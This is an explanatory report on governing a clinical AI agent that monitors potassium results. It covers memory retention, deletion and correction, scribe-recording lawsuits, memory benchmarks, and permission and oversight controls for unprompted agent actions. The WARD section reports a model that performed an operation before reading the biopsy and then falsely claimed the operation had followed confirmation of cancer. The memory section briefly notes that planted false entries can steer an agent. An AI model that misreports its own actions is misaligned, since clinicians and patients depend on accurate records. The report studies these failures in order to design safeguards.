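Users consent to storage under the service's privacy terms, and PIA masks identifying details before it saves a record. Users can correct or delete their records at any time. But PIA keeps each turn of the conversation twice, once as typed records and once in an associative memory that links related facts. Yoon and colleagues place correction and deletion "at the record layer" but don't say whether a deletion also reaches the associative memory, and they report no test of deletion. PIA builds its running summary of the user from the associative memory, so if a deleted fact remains there, the next rebuild could return it to the summary the assistant reads.

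PIA's instructions also tell the model to keep a statement when in doubt, because a missed fact cannot be recovered. This makes sense for a consumer app whose only source is the conversation. A hospital's agent can usually find a missed fact again in the chart, so it should discard what it is unsure about.

Governed state has drawbacks that its advocates say little about. People have to define the entry types and settle conflicts between entries. Ding and colleagues describe one clinical design that keeps the patient's own account separate from the official chart and flags any discrepancy, so the latest statement does not simply overwrite the earlier one. That seems safer, but every flag gives a clinician more work. Some useful facts also fit no entry type, such as the fact that a neighbour drives the patient to the clinic on Thursdays. For the potassium agent, it would be reasonable to require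 a governed entry for anything that can change a clinical proposal, and to allow short free-text notes about practical arrangements if they expire early.

### Limits on what the agent may read

Limiting what the agent can read also limits what it can store. Jason Elrod, the security chief at MultiCare, a health system in the Pacific Northwest, says in IT Brew's *How to prepare for a healthcare AI audit* that he cares less about an AI label than about "what data it can see, what systems it can touch". The potassium agent needs potassium and kidney results, the drug list, dialysis status and contact preferences, but not psychotherapy notes. Clinic notes are a harder case because they may contain the only explanation for a result, such as three days of vomiting. The committee could let the agent search only recent notes, for example those from the past 30 days, and accept that it will miss some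 older explanations.

The limits should follow the data when the agent hands work to another program. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes that access can only shrink as work passes from one program to the next. A program that writes the message to the patient would receive his name, language and appointment date but not his drug list. Tallam also proposes rules that depend on what has already happened in a session. An agent that has read confidential material could be blocked from sending anything outside the organisation for the rest of that session, even though either step would be acceptable alone. Tallam has tested only the core of the software that makes these decisions and has not yet run a full trial with working agents.

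In the United States, HIPAA's Privacy Rule (45 CFR 164.502(b)) requires hospitals and their vendors to make reasonable efforts to limit patient information to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The exception for treatment covers only disclosures to a health care provider and requests by one. It doesn't cover the hospital's internal uses, for which the hospital has to decide which categories of information each role needs. A software vendor isn't a provider, so sending it the chart isn't exempt merely because the agent helps with treatment. The hospital may send an entire record only if it can specifically justify needing all of it. The simplest way to comply is probably to define an access role for the agent, as the hospital would for a clerk who follows up on potassium results.

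### Duties to keep and duties to erase

HIPAA does not set a period for keeping medical records, and it gives patients no general right to have them erased. State law usually sets the minimum period. California's licensing rules require hospitals to keep patient records for at least seven years after discharge, and New York's require at least six. Both states require longer periods for many children.

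These rules cover the agent's notes only if the notes belong to the patient's record. HIPAA's rights of access and amendment extend to any records that a provider uses to make decisions about individuals, which suggests that the notes do belong, even if a vendor calls them system data. The note about the damaged sample influenced when a patient had his next blood test, so it very likely counts. The patient could then ask to read it and request an amendment. If the hospital agrees, it may keep the original entry, but it has to link the correction to it and make reasonable efforts to inform vendors that may rely on the old version.

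The hospital therefore needs one period during which the agent can read a note like this and another, often years longer, for keeping the decision record that shows how the agent used it. A blanket policy of "delete after 90 days" could breach a record-keeping rule if staff follow it literally, and it misleads patients if staff quietly keep the records.

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives patients of European hospitals an explicit right to have their data erased. It has exceptions for data that the law requires the hospital to keep, for legal claims, and for public-interest purposes in public health. The public-health exception refers to care provided by professionals bound to secrecy. How far it covers ordinary treatment is debatable, but a national duty to keep medical records will often apply anyway. All these exceptions apply only as far as keeping the data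 is necessary. A hospital may have to keep a potassium result in the chart but have no good reason to leave the same result in a vendor's fault log. When the hospital erases data, Article 19 obliges it to tell those who received the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

### What happens to scribe recordings

The potassium agent does not record anyone, but it reads notes drafted by ambient scribes, and a later version might call patients itself. Disputes about what scribes store have also reached the courts. According to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*, one vendor, Abridge, supports more than 100 million clinical conversations a year.

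At MultiCare, the clinician asks the patient's permission before turning on the recording device. IT Brew reports that the system switches off automatically at the end of the meeting or when the clinician leaves the patient's chart. This prevents the device from accidentally recording the next patient or a conversation in the corridor, but it doesn't affect what happens to the audio already captured.

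HIPAA has no specific rule on telling patients about AI scribes, and states have begun to set their own. PYMNTS reports that Louisiana requires a spoken disclosure before recording, while Rhode Island requires notice to the patient and a review of the note. California generally requires the consent of everyone in the conversation.

The first of several lawsuits came from San Diego, where a patient sued Sharp HealthCare over its use of ambient AI. He says he learned of the recording by reading his notes from a July 2025 visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*). His complaint also alleges that staff falsely documented patients' consent (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). In April 2026, patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare. Their complaint objects to the recording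 and to sending conversations to outside systems for processing (Washington, Gueretta and Matulic, 2026, *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*). According to TechTarget, the suit relies on California's all-party consent rule.

By November the complaints had moved on to what vendors do with the recordings. Ferrarin (2026), in *Highmark Health Network Hit With Suit Over AI Recording Use*, reports a case against Allegheny Health Network in Pennsylvania state court. According to National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room*, the hospital allegedly told patients about the tool but not that Abridge would receive their conversations and could keep them for its own commercial purposes. On 20 November a mother sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI* says she accuses the vendor of retaining recordings or transcripts and using data from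 the visits to improve its models. These are all allegations, but if courts accept these claims about vendors, asking patients for permission to record will not be enough.

Clinicians often can't give patients a fuller explanation. Therapists at Kaiser Permanente told American Community Media that the consent process leaves out where recordings are stored, for how long and who has access, and that management declined to tell them when they asked (*Your mental health provider might be secretly tracking sessions with AI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). One of the therapists sits on a union bargaining committee, so she isn't a neutral witness, but a hospital could answer the complaint by publishing the retention period. Abridge advises clinicians to ask for consent and offers sample wording. The company says it uses anonymised data, obtained with consent, for research and development, according to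 ICT&health's Dutch report *Rechtszaak VS over mogelijke privacy schending AI-verslaglegging*, which still finds it unclear how far everyday consultations are used for training.

In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a federal judge in California let a privacy claim proceed against a company whose AI took pizza orders by telephone. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) explains that she used a "capability" test to decide whether the company was a third party to the call. Under that test, it matters whether a vendor could use the conversation for its own purposes, even if it has not done so. The decision may matter for clinical AI, because a hospital facing the same test would be safer with a vendor that could not reuse the audio than with one that merely said it didn't.

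Few figures on deletion have been published. According to de Marco's report on the Sharp case, audio stays on the vendor's servers for about a month. A shorter period would better protect privacy, because a recording captures everything the doctor would have left out of the note, such as a daughter's remark, and each extra day gives a thief or a litigant more time to obtain it.

But the recording is also the only independent evidence of whether the note is right. Suppose a scribe writes that a patient takes spironolactone daily when he said he had stopped. The potassium agent reads the note and wrongly attributes his next high potassium reading to the drug. If the audio has been deleted, the patient has only his word to challenge the chart. The same problem arises in the Sharp case, where a recording that began with the request for permission could show whether the patient agreed.

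A Washington trial judge has ruled that ambient AI recordings serve an administrative purpose and that a patient had no legal right to them. In the AMA article *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, Henry calls the decision a win for physicians and compares the recordings to handwritten notes. The comparison is not very convincing, because handwritten notes contain only what the doctor chose to write down, while a recording contains the patient's own words. If other courts follow this ruling, a hospital could keep the audio to defend itself while refusing it to a patient who disputes the note.

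The better compromise is to keep the recording for a short, published period that starts on the day the patient can read the signed note. He would have, say, 30 days to challenge the note, and a challenge would stop the deletion and give him access to the relevant passage of the recording. If the hospital wants to keep recordings longer to measure how accurate its scribe is, it could keep a small sample from patients who have separately agreed to that.

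### A retention schedule for the potassium agent

The periods below are illustrative, and a real hospital would check them against its state's rules. The owners match the division of authority the hospital has already agreed on.

| Item | Purpose | Owner | Period | Correction | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Handle one result | EHR analyst | Until the task ends | None needed | Automatic |
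| Session history | Resume interrupted tasks | EHR analyst | 7 days | Add a correcting entry | Automatic; the agent cannot search it for other tasks |
| Note on a damaged sample | Explain one past result | Clinical lead | Agent can read it for 90 days | Laboratory changes it; clinician can flag it | Leaves the patient store and every copy the agent can search |
| Contact preference | Reach the patient | Treating clinic | 12 months, unless the patient confirms it | Patient asks; clinic staff enter the change | Old value leaves the agent's memory at once |
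| Clinician's layout preferences | Arrange drafts | The clinician | Until she changes them or leaves | The clinician | The clinician or an analyst |
| Clinician's approval habits | None accepted | AI committee | Not stored | Does not apply | Analyst removes any found |
| Scribe audio and transcripts | Not needed; the agent reads signed notes only | Privacy officer | Agent has no access | Clinician amends the note | Under the separate scribe policy |
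| Vendor's copy of the text | Trace faults | Privacy officer | 30 days | None; the hospital corrects the source | Vendor deletes and confirms in writing |
| Decision records and audit log | Investigate and answer for actions | Patient safety officer | At least as long as the medical record | Linked correction; the original stays | Only after the legal period, and after a check for open claims |
| Training on any of these | None accepted | AI committee | Not permitted | Does not apply | Contract forbids it |

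The rule that the sample note explains only the August result protects the patient from the error with the 6.1 reading. The note's 90-day expiry would not have prevented that error by itself, because the note would still have been available if the reading had arrived in October. The expiry limits how much old information builds up and removes a useless entry that an agent might misread.

The contact preference has the opposite problem, because it stays useful for years but can go out of date at any time. When it comes up for renewal, a receptionist can ask the patient whether he still prefers the telephone. If nobody asks, the agent uses the hospital's usual way of reaching patients, with little loss.

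Deleted notes also have to stay deleted after a system failure. Backups keep old copies until the hospital overwrites them, so restoring last week's backup would bring back every note that has expired since. The records staff can keep a list of deleted entries, with their reference numbers but not their content, and use it to repeat the deletions after any restoration. If a patient makes a claim, the patient safety officer suspends deletion of that patient's entries, including the vendor's copies. The agent still loses access to expired notes on the normal date.

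## Testing and correcting what the system remembers

A retention schedule limits how long the potassium agent can use a note, but a note can be wrong when the agent writes it or become wrong a week later. Ding and colleagues point out in their survey of always-on agents that screening the current request does not help with such errors, because they are already in the agent's memory. The hospital has to test the memory itself and needs a way to correct it.

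### How a memory goes wrong

The simplest failure is an outdated fact. A patient stops spironolactone in March, but the agent's February note still lists him as taking it. When his potassium comes back at 5.7 in April, the agent attributes the reading to the drug, and nobody looks for the real cause, a failing kidney. According to the same survey, an old summary can outrank newer evidence in a search if it matches the query more closely.

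A temporary instruction can become a permanent rule. Suppose a doctor tells the agent to hold a patient's repeat test until he is back from holiday on Monday. If the agent stores "hold repeat tests for this patient", it will delay the next one too. A reviewer who compares the note with the chart may well approve it, since the doctor did say it. The agent should not store any instruction without an end date.

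The agent can also file one person's history under another's name. For example, a woman might use her own portal account to ask whether her father, who has kidney disease, can use a salt substitute. If the agent records the kidney disease as hers, it will misread her results from then on. An ambient scribe that mixes up speakers can put the same error in the chart before the agent reads it.

Summarising loses details. For example, "Spironolactone stopped on 10 March because potassium reached 5.9" becomes "spironolactone stopped". The shorter note is true, but the next doctor to see the patient's swollen ankles could restart the drug without knowing about the high potassium.

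A memory store can fail even when every entry is correct, because a search through hundreds of similar notes may miss the one that matters. People can also plant false entries, which can influence the agent long after the session ends.

### What happens when the store fills up

In *MedMemoryBench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the term "memory saturation" for the effect of an overfull store. Several of them work at Ant Group, a Chinese company whose health assistant has tens of millions of users. The team based 20 synthetic patients with chronic diseases on de-identified cases and used language models to write a year of consultations, about 100 conversations per patient. Thirteen licensed physicians checked the material. The conversations include facts that become important later, such as an allergy or a treatment the patient can't afford. After every ten conversations, the researchers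 tested each memory system on the conversations so far, using 1,939 questions in all.

They then repeated the test with roughly 200 extra conversations per patient mixed in. Some were general health questions, such as how to prevent flu, and in others the patient asked on behalf of a relative with his own illnesses. GPT-5.1 wrote the answers in the main runs, so the differences between methods come from the memory. All 12 memory and search methods scored lower overall with the extra conversations, and so did a control that put the raw history into the context window. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the control and four of the methods.

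| Method | All questions, clean | All questions, extra conversations | Latest-state questions, clean | Latest-state questions, extra conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history in the context window | 51.6 | 38.8 | 76.6 | 65.8 |
| Similarity search over stored notes | 42.2 | 40.8 | 55.0 | 65.0 |
| Letta (keeps key facts always in view) | 51.2 | 41.6 | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| A-Mem (structured notes) | 44.8 | 29.3 | 52.0 | 28.0 |
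| Mem0 (many short facts) | 39.2 | 35.8 | 53.5 | 60.0 |

Contrary to the overall pattern, five methods improved on questions about the patient's latest state. The benchmark has only 195 such questions, so some of the improvement may be due to chance. The hardest questions required a chain of reasoning across several memories, and no method answered more than about 16% of them correctly with the extra conversations included.

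Depending on the method, 60% to 92% of the systems' wrong answers were confident statements rather than admissions that the information was missing. These percentages are approximate because Wang and colleagues detected admissions by searching for set phrases.

They attribute Letta's strong results largely to a small block of key facts that it always keeps in the context window. On open questions that depended on a patient's particular constraints, adding the extra conversations lowered Letta's score only from 52.9% to 49.5%, while A-Mem's fell from 40.6% to 25.5%. For the potassium agent, the block could hold the patient's dialysis status and any drug that raises potassium, including those he recently stopped.

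The extra conversations had nothing to do with the patient's own care, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a full store from that of a badly filtered one. A hospital that keeps general questions and relatives' illnesses out of the patient store would avoid much of the problem. Real patients also forget doses, contradict themselves and leave out important details, and scores from synthetic patients do not show how often a memory would be wrong under those conditions.

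### Finding the right page

*When OpenClaw Meets Hospital* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a hospital system based on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. Each agent has its own restricted computer account and can only use pre-approved clinical functions and read or write documents. Agents never message each other, so if a patient's agent detects an abnormal reading, it writes an entry in the record for the doctor's agent to find. The system logs every write with a version number.

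The memory is page-indexed, so the agent searches it much as a person uses a table of contents. For example, a doctor might ask how a patient's potassium has changed since starting spironolactone.

1. The system has already filed every document as a page in a tree of folders, with one folder for the patient and, inside it, one for each hospital admission.
2. Each folder has a manifest, a list in which a language model has described every item in a line, with its type and date.
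3. The agent reads the patient's manifest and picks the admissions that look relevant.
4. It reads the manifests for those admissions and picks the pages it needs, in this case laboratory results and prescriptions.
5. It opens only those pages and answers from them.

When someone adds or changes a page, a language model rewrites the line that describes it, and when someone deletes a page, the system removes its line. Manifests higher up change only if the model judges that the folder's overall description has changed materially.

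Yang and colleagues tested only this memory design. They asked 300 questions about the de-identified records of 100 patients from MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital. They compared the manifest search with standard retrieval, which cuts documents into passages and returns the documents whose passages have embeddings closest to the question's. A stronger version of standard retrieval first narrowed the search to one admission if the question named it. That version and the manifest search each found 88% of the pages needed, but 78% of the pages the manifest search opened were relevant, against 35% for the stronger version. Part of this gap arises because standard retrieval had a target of ten documents even when the question needed only one.

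The manifests helped most on questions that spanned several admissions, where the agent found 85% of the needed pages with them, against 70% with the stronger standard method. On questions about a single document, the standard method did better, 96% to 87%. In all 13 of the manifest search's misses on these questions, the agent was asked for the patient's main complaint and opened the emergency triage sheet, while the reference answer came from the discharge summary.

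A search that averages 85% can still mislead a doctor. For 47 of the 100 questions that spanned several admissions, the manifest search missed at least one page needed for the answer. If the missing page records that a doctor stopped spironolactone, the remaining pages will consistently suggest that the patient still takes it.

The comparison also favours the manifests somewhat. One language model, Kimi K2.5, wrote the manifests, navigated them, wrote the questions with access to the manifests, and graded the answers. Questions written from an index tend to suit a search through that index. The records also did not change during the test, so it could not show how often manifests go out of date, a risk that Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

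### Seeing the evidence without acting on it

A model may fail to use the relevant parts of a patient's record even when they are in its input. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Acting*, measured this with a benchmark called WARD. It contains 40 de-identified patient histories from one institution, with reference answers that a panel of 20 physicians reviewed. At each of 240 decision points, such as the arrival of a pathology report, the model received the record up to that moment and had to pick out the relevant evidence, describe the patient's current state and propose the next actions.

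Twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced usable answers. Scores ran from 0 to 100, and both missed items and wrong additions lowered them. The median score was 48 for picking out evidence, 18 for the patient's state and 12 for next actions. When models picked out evidence linked to a conclusion or a critical action, they still missed that conclusion or action 74% to 91% of the time. The best model made 16% of the changes to the patient's state that new information required.

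The scoring is strict enough that even physicians scored low. Three physicians who did the same task at 50 of the decision points averaged 28 for the patient's state and 35 for next actions, compared with 15 and 16 for the models. The gap between physicians and models is therefore more informative than the models' low scores alone. Another language model judged whether differently worded answers matched, and using a different model as judge raised the best score on required changes from 16% to 25%. The cases are also unusual, since the researchers chose them for their difficult decisions and 35 of the 40 patients had cancer.

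Each decision point was a fresh request, and the model never saw its earlier answers, so these decision points do not test memory. If anything, that makes the result more worrying for the potassium agent, because the models were given the full available record, which is more than most memories can supply, and still failed to draw the right conclusions. Checking that the agent can recall that spironolactone was stopped does not show whether its next draft will take that into account.

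In a second part of WARD, four models worked through ten simulated cases with tools and a running memory of their own actions. Only one of the 40 runs reached the end, although invalid output or connection faults cut 13 short. In 16 of the 39 unfinished runs, reviewers found that the model did not adapt to new evidence. In one case, GPT-5.6 Terra performed the main operation before reading the biopsy result, then stated that the operation had followed confirmation of cancer. An agent that saved that statement would have stored a false memory that nobody had planted.

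### The insert, change and delete test

None of these experiments tested what remained after a fact was deleted. Synthetic patients and old de-identified records also can't show how a particular vendor's product behaves with a particular hospital's charts. The hospital can find out by giving the agent an invented patient in a test copy of the record system. The dates and values below are illustrative. Testers can run the whole sequence in a day or two if they can change the test system's clock.

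| Date | What the tester does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Inserts a prescription for spironolactone, "for ankle swelling after a flight to Lima", and then files a potassium of 5.6 | The draft names the drug as a possible cause |
| 10 March | Stops the drug in the chart because potassium reached 5.9 | The agent's entry shows the stop, its date and the reason |
| 11 March to 19 April | Adds 200 unrelated results and messages, including one about a relative who takes spironolactone | The relative's drug does not appear under the patient's name |
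| 20 April | Files a potassium of 5.7, then asks whether the patient takes spironolactone now and whether he took it on 1 March | The draft looks for another cause; the answers are no and yes |
| 21 April | Deletes the drug from the test chart and from the agent's memory | The system lists every place it deleted from |
| 22 April, and again a week later | Asks in different words, files another high result and searches every store the agent can reach | No answer, draft or summary contains the drug's history or the flight |

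The test includes the flight to Lima because a language model could hardly guess it. Spironolactone is a common cause of high potassium, so a model might mention it without remembering anything about this patient. The first row is needed because an agent that never stored the fact would pass the deletion test without deleting anything.

In April, the tester has to read the draft as well as the answers. An agent may correctly answer that the patient stopped the drug and still draft a message telling him to stop it. WARD measures this kind of failure. The question about 1 March checks that, after a change, the system still shows that the patient once took the drug. After a deletion, the agent should find nothing.

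A hospital would rarely delete a real patient's prescription from the chart. The tester does so here because the agent could otherwise read the drug there, and its answer wouldn't show what it remembers. The decision records from February should remain, and the tester confirms that the agent can't search them. The second check, a week later, catches a deleted fact that returns when the system rebuilds its summaries.

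One passing run proves little, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If 20 runs all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs, all passing. Software can run most of these, with a person reading a sample of the drafts. The hospital should repeat the test before accepting a new model version and after any vendor release that affects the memory.

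### Making a correction reach every copy

Suppose a pharmacist notices that the agent still lists spironolactone for a real patient who stopped it in March. Changing that entry is easy, but the outdated information may also be in the running summary, a manifest, drafts waiting for the duty doctor, and the memory of a second agent that reminds patients to collect prescriptions.

A correction should start at the source. If the chart is wrong, a clinician should correct it, and the system should then update the agent's entry from the chart and rebuild the summary from the corrected entries. Asking a language model to edit the old summary is riskier, because the model may remove the drug's name but leave the claim that "high readings are due to medication". The page-indexed design could also keep outdated information in its higher manifests, because they change only when a model classifies the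 difference as material, and one stopped drug might not qualify.

After a correction, the system should withdraw any unsigned draft that used the old entry and prepare it again. If the doctor has already signed one, the software can't undo her decision, but it can list the affected patients for the clinical lead's team. Someone may need to telephone a patient whose repeat test is still a week away. All of this requires the system to record which entries, and which versions of them, each summary and draft used. The version numbers in Yang and colleagues' design would help, because they show which drafts came before the correction.

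Some copies, particularly those at the vendor, will take longer to correct. Until the hospital has confirmation that a copy the agent can read is up to date, the agent should treat the fact as unknown. Here, it would ask whether the patient still takes spironolactone rather than assume either answer.

### What the clinician sees when memory and chart disagree

When the chart conflicts with the agent's memory, the system should not automatically treat the chart as correct. A doctor may have stopped a prescription in March while the patient kept taking leftover tablets. If the patient mentioned this to a nurse by telephone and the agent kept a note of it, the agent's memory is more accurate than the chart's drug list.

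The duty doctor therefore needs to see both entries beside the potassium result, each with its source and date: "Chart: spironolactone stopped 10 March. Telephone note, 2 April: patient still takes it on some days." Below them, the draft should state the agent's assumption, for example that the patient may be taking the drug. Otherwise she can't tell which entry affected the proposed date for the repeat test.

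She should be able to confirm the chart, correct it, or send the patient a question from the same screen. Until she does, the agent should propose the more cautious of the two plans. For a potassium of 5.7, that means an early repeat test whether or not he takes the drug. The agent should also report when it has found nothing, because the systems in MedMemoryBench often gave confident wrong answers.

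With sixty drafts in the queue, she can't settle every discrepancy. The screen should interrupt her only when a discrepancy could change what the agent proposes or how urgent it is. The clinic's receptionist can handle a discrepancy over whether the patient prefers morning calls.

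## Deciding when the system may act unprompted

Before the agent goes live, the hospital has to decide which events may start it and how far it may go before a person steps in. After a potassium result of 5.7, for example, the agent could open the patient's chart, read his drug list and send the duty doctor a draft message about the result, all without being asked.

### Starting, advising, preparing and carrying out

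An action counts as unprompted when nobody asks for it at that moment, even if someone gave a standing instruction earlier. Suppose a doctor tells the agent on Monday to watch a patient's potassium all week, and it drafts an order when Thursday's result arrives. That order is unprompted, and the doctor may be off duty by then. Anything the agent adds beyond a request is also unprompted, such as a repeat-test order when the doctor asked only for a summary of results.

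*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition. An agent is proactive when it introduces something its instructions did not entail, such as a new goal or a different moment to act, and when it could have stayed silent instead. A timer that the user set beforehand is not proactive, because the rule already fixes what will happen and when. By this definition, the potassium agent is following a rule when it drafts a repeat test for every result above 5.5, but it becomes proactive when it also suggests reviewing the patient's spironolactone. The broader definition is better for setting permissions, because a needless blood test is the same nuisance to the patient whether it came from a fixed rule or from the agent's own initiative. The narrower one helps with testing, because staff can list everything a fixed rule will do but not everything the agent might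 add.

Agents that start unprompted differ in how much they then do. An agent may only advise, telling the doctor that a patient should have a repeat test tomorrow and leaving her to arrange it. It may prepare a complete order that needs only her signature. Or it may carry out the action itself, sending the order to the laboratory or a message to the patient. People often call all of these behaviours, including starting unprompted, "acting autonomously", but a system can have any one of them without the others. Some systems, for example, wait for a request and then carry out everything themselves.

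Preparing an action is riskier than advising, even though a person makes the final decision in both cases. Signing a finished order takes less effort than writing one, so a wrong draft leads to a wrong order more easily than wrong advice does.

Tang and colleagues also count silence as one of an agent's choices, alongside asking, assisting and acting. If the potassium agent classifies a high reading as false and does nothing, nobody sees a draft or can disagree with the decision. The hospital's permission therefore has to cover the cases the agent may drop as well as those it may pursue.

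### AI Consult, which starts unasked but only advises

Penda Health runs a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a clinician with three years of training and a supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the officers' notes for errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the tool. The first, from February 2024, ran only when the clinician pressed a button. Penda's reviewers scored 100 cases from this version and found no unsafe answers, but clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits.

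The second version starts by itself whenever the clinician finishes a key field in the record, such as the diagnosis or medications, and moves on. OpenAI's GPT-4o then reads the notes so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that she can ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her decision unchanged.

Penda needed several attempts to find the right trigger. It first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was uncomfortable taking it back. Later, testers found that acknowledging a red alert counted as a new event, so one pop-up set off another. The potassium agent could trigger itself in the same way if a draft it files counts as new activity on the patient's record.

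From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to half its clinicians in a study of nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated a sample of 5,666. After a month to get used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters. Agreement between raters on whether a visit contained an error was only fair.

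At first, clinicians mostly carried on as before, and 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, although clinicians in the comparison group never saw theirs. Penda then coached its staff and told each clinician how her rate compared with her colleagues'. The share fell to 20% among those with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. This made the tool more effective, but tracking how clinicians respond to alerts also puts pressure on them to comply. A hospital that ranked its duty doctors by how often they accepted the agent's drafts would weaken their review of those drafts, which it relies on as a check.

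Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial of the tool, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Three of the authors were Penda staff. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the tool reduced treatment failure. Failure was also so rare that even a real improvement would have been hard to detect. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans did get better ratings with the tool, and the University of Birmingham put that result in its headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions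 in real-world primary care trial*.

Individual clinicians describe more striking cases. One, Njeri, told an NPR reporter that without the tool she would have missed a child's condition: "That child would have just gone home" (Michigan Public, 2026). The trial can't rule out such cases, but it suggests they are too few to change the average result much.

The trial's most useful data for setting permissions come from an expert review of 1,000 red-alert outputs. The panel rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Because AI Consult only advises, the clinician could discard the bad outputs. If a similar share of the potassium agent's 400 daily actions were unsafe, and the agent carried them all out itself, about 17 patients a day would be exposed to an unsafe action. That figure is only illustrative, because the tasks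 differ.

The same review is also evidence against relying on people, because an approval step discards good proposals as well as bad ones. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases, and the panel judged their decisions on whether to follow it unjustified in 72%.

Few agents in the research literature start work unprompted. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) scored 49 published agents on seven dimensions of design. An agent got full marks for event-triggered activation if it continuously monitored outside signals and started work when they met a condition. Three agents did this, one did so partially, and 45 did not. About 86% of the 49 agents, including two of the three self-starting ones (Agent Hospital and SurgBox), had no point during a run at which a person could approve or redirect them.

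The study covers research systems described in papers from October 2023 to June 2025, so it does not show how many commercial agents act unprompted today. But a hospital switching on an agent that acts unprompted will find few published designs to learn from.

### One agent on three scales

Several groups have proposed scales of autonomy, which a hospital might hope to use instead of examining each action. The oldest of the three below is from the AMA, which added it to the US billing codes for 2023. It classes AI as assistive if it detects relevant data for the physician, augmentative if it analyses the data and the physician interprets the output, and autonomous if it interprets the data and reaches conclusions by itself. Autonomous software has three grades. At grade I, it offers options that a physician must carry out. At grade II, it starts an option but alerts the physician, who can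 override it. At grade III, it starts managing the patient, and the physician must take the initiative to object.

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) uses four levels to decide how researchers should test a system. L0 explains medical facts, L1 extracts and organises information, L2 makes recommendations, and L3 plans and acts under supervision. The paper's example of L3 is a system that gathers earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for sign-off, which closely matches the potassium agent.

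In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) base their levels of autonomy on scales for self-driving cars and surgical robots. At Level 1, an assistant answers explicit queries. At Level 2, an agent divides up a task and uses tools, and a clinician reviews the output before any clinical action. At Level 3, the agent runs whole workflows and calls a person only for exceptions. They say no current system fully reaches Level 3, though a pilot in Utah has let software renew some prescriptions.

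| Scale | Levels, from least to most independent | Where the potassium agent falls |
|---|---|---|
| AMA billing codes | Assistive; augmentative; autonomous I, II and III | Autonomous I, or augmentative if the doctor's review counts as the interpretation |
| Ye and colleagues | L0, L1, L2, L3 | L3, the top |
| Zhu and colleagues | Level 1, Level 2, Level 3 | Level 2, the middle |

A vendor could therefore truthfully call its product "Level 3" when it only drafts orders for signature, while a buyer who knew the other scale would expect it to run the clinic. AI Consult fits the scale by Zhu and colleagues poorly, because the scale's higher levels combine starting unprompted with doing more. Unlike a Level 1 assistant, AI Consult starts without a query, but it doesn't use tools to carry out tasks as a Level 2 agent does.

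Scales like these are useful for billing and for choosing tests, but they give a product a single grade. The potassium agent will need different permissions for different actions. It could safely page a doctor by itself, but it needs a signature to order a blood test and should never change a dose.

### Permission for each action

Hospitals already have detailed rules about software access, but most of them concern who may see which data. Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, argues that these rules don't capture the risk of an agent. He would judge an agent by the damage it could do, which depends on whether someone can reverse the action, whether it touches a live system of record, and how far its effects spread before a person sees them. On this view, an agent that can only read the EHR is less dangerous than one that can write to it, however sensitive the records are. Hughes develops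 AI products and offers no data, but the example of the potassium agent supports his argument. A repeat-test order contains almost nothing confidential, but placing it for the wrong week could kill someone.

Reading can cause harm, and the argument goes too far if it suggests otherwise. An agent that reads psychotherapy notes may repeat them in a message to a patient's shared family account, and nobody can reverse that disclosure. Data sensitivity should continue to determine what the agent may read, though it is a poor guide to what the agent may do with that information.

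An action should count as reversible only if someone will check it while it can still be cancelled. A blood test can be cancelled until the blood is drawn, but if the draw is on Wednesday and nobody reviews the agent's orders until Friday, the order is irreversible in practice. For each action, the hospital should record how long it can be reversed and who will check it during that time.

In *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026) propose software that would enforce permissions at this level of detail. They divide an agent's work into "skills", each with a card that states its purpose, the patients it covers, the inputs it needs, the evidence behind it and the review it requires. One skill of the potassium agent might be "propose a date for a repeat potassium test in an adult outpatient", with dialysis patients excluded. The agent can suggest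 any step, but a separate program, the Clinical Harness, checks each step against the skill's card and blocks it if there is no card or the card doesn't cover the patient.

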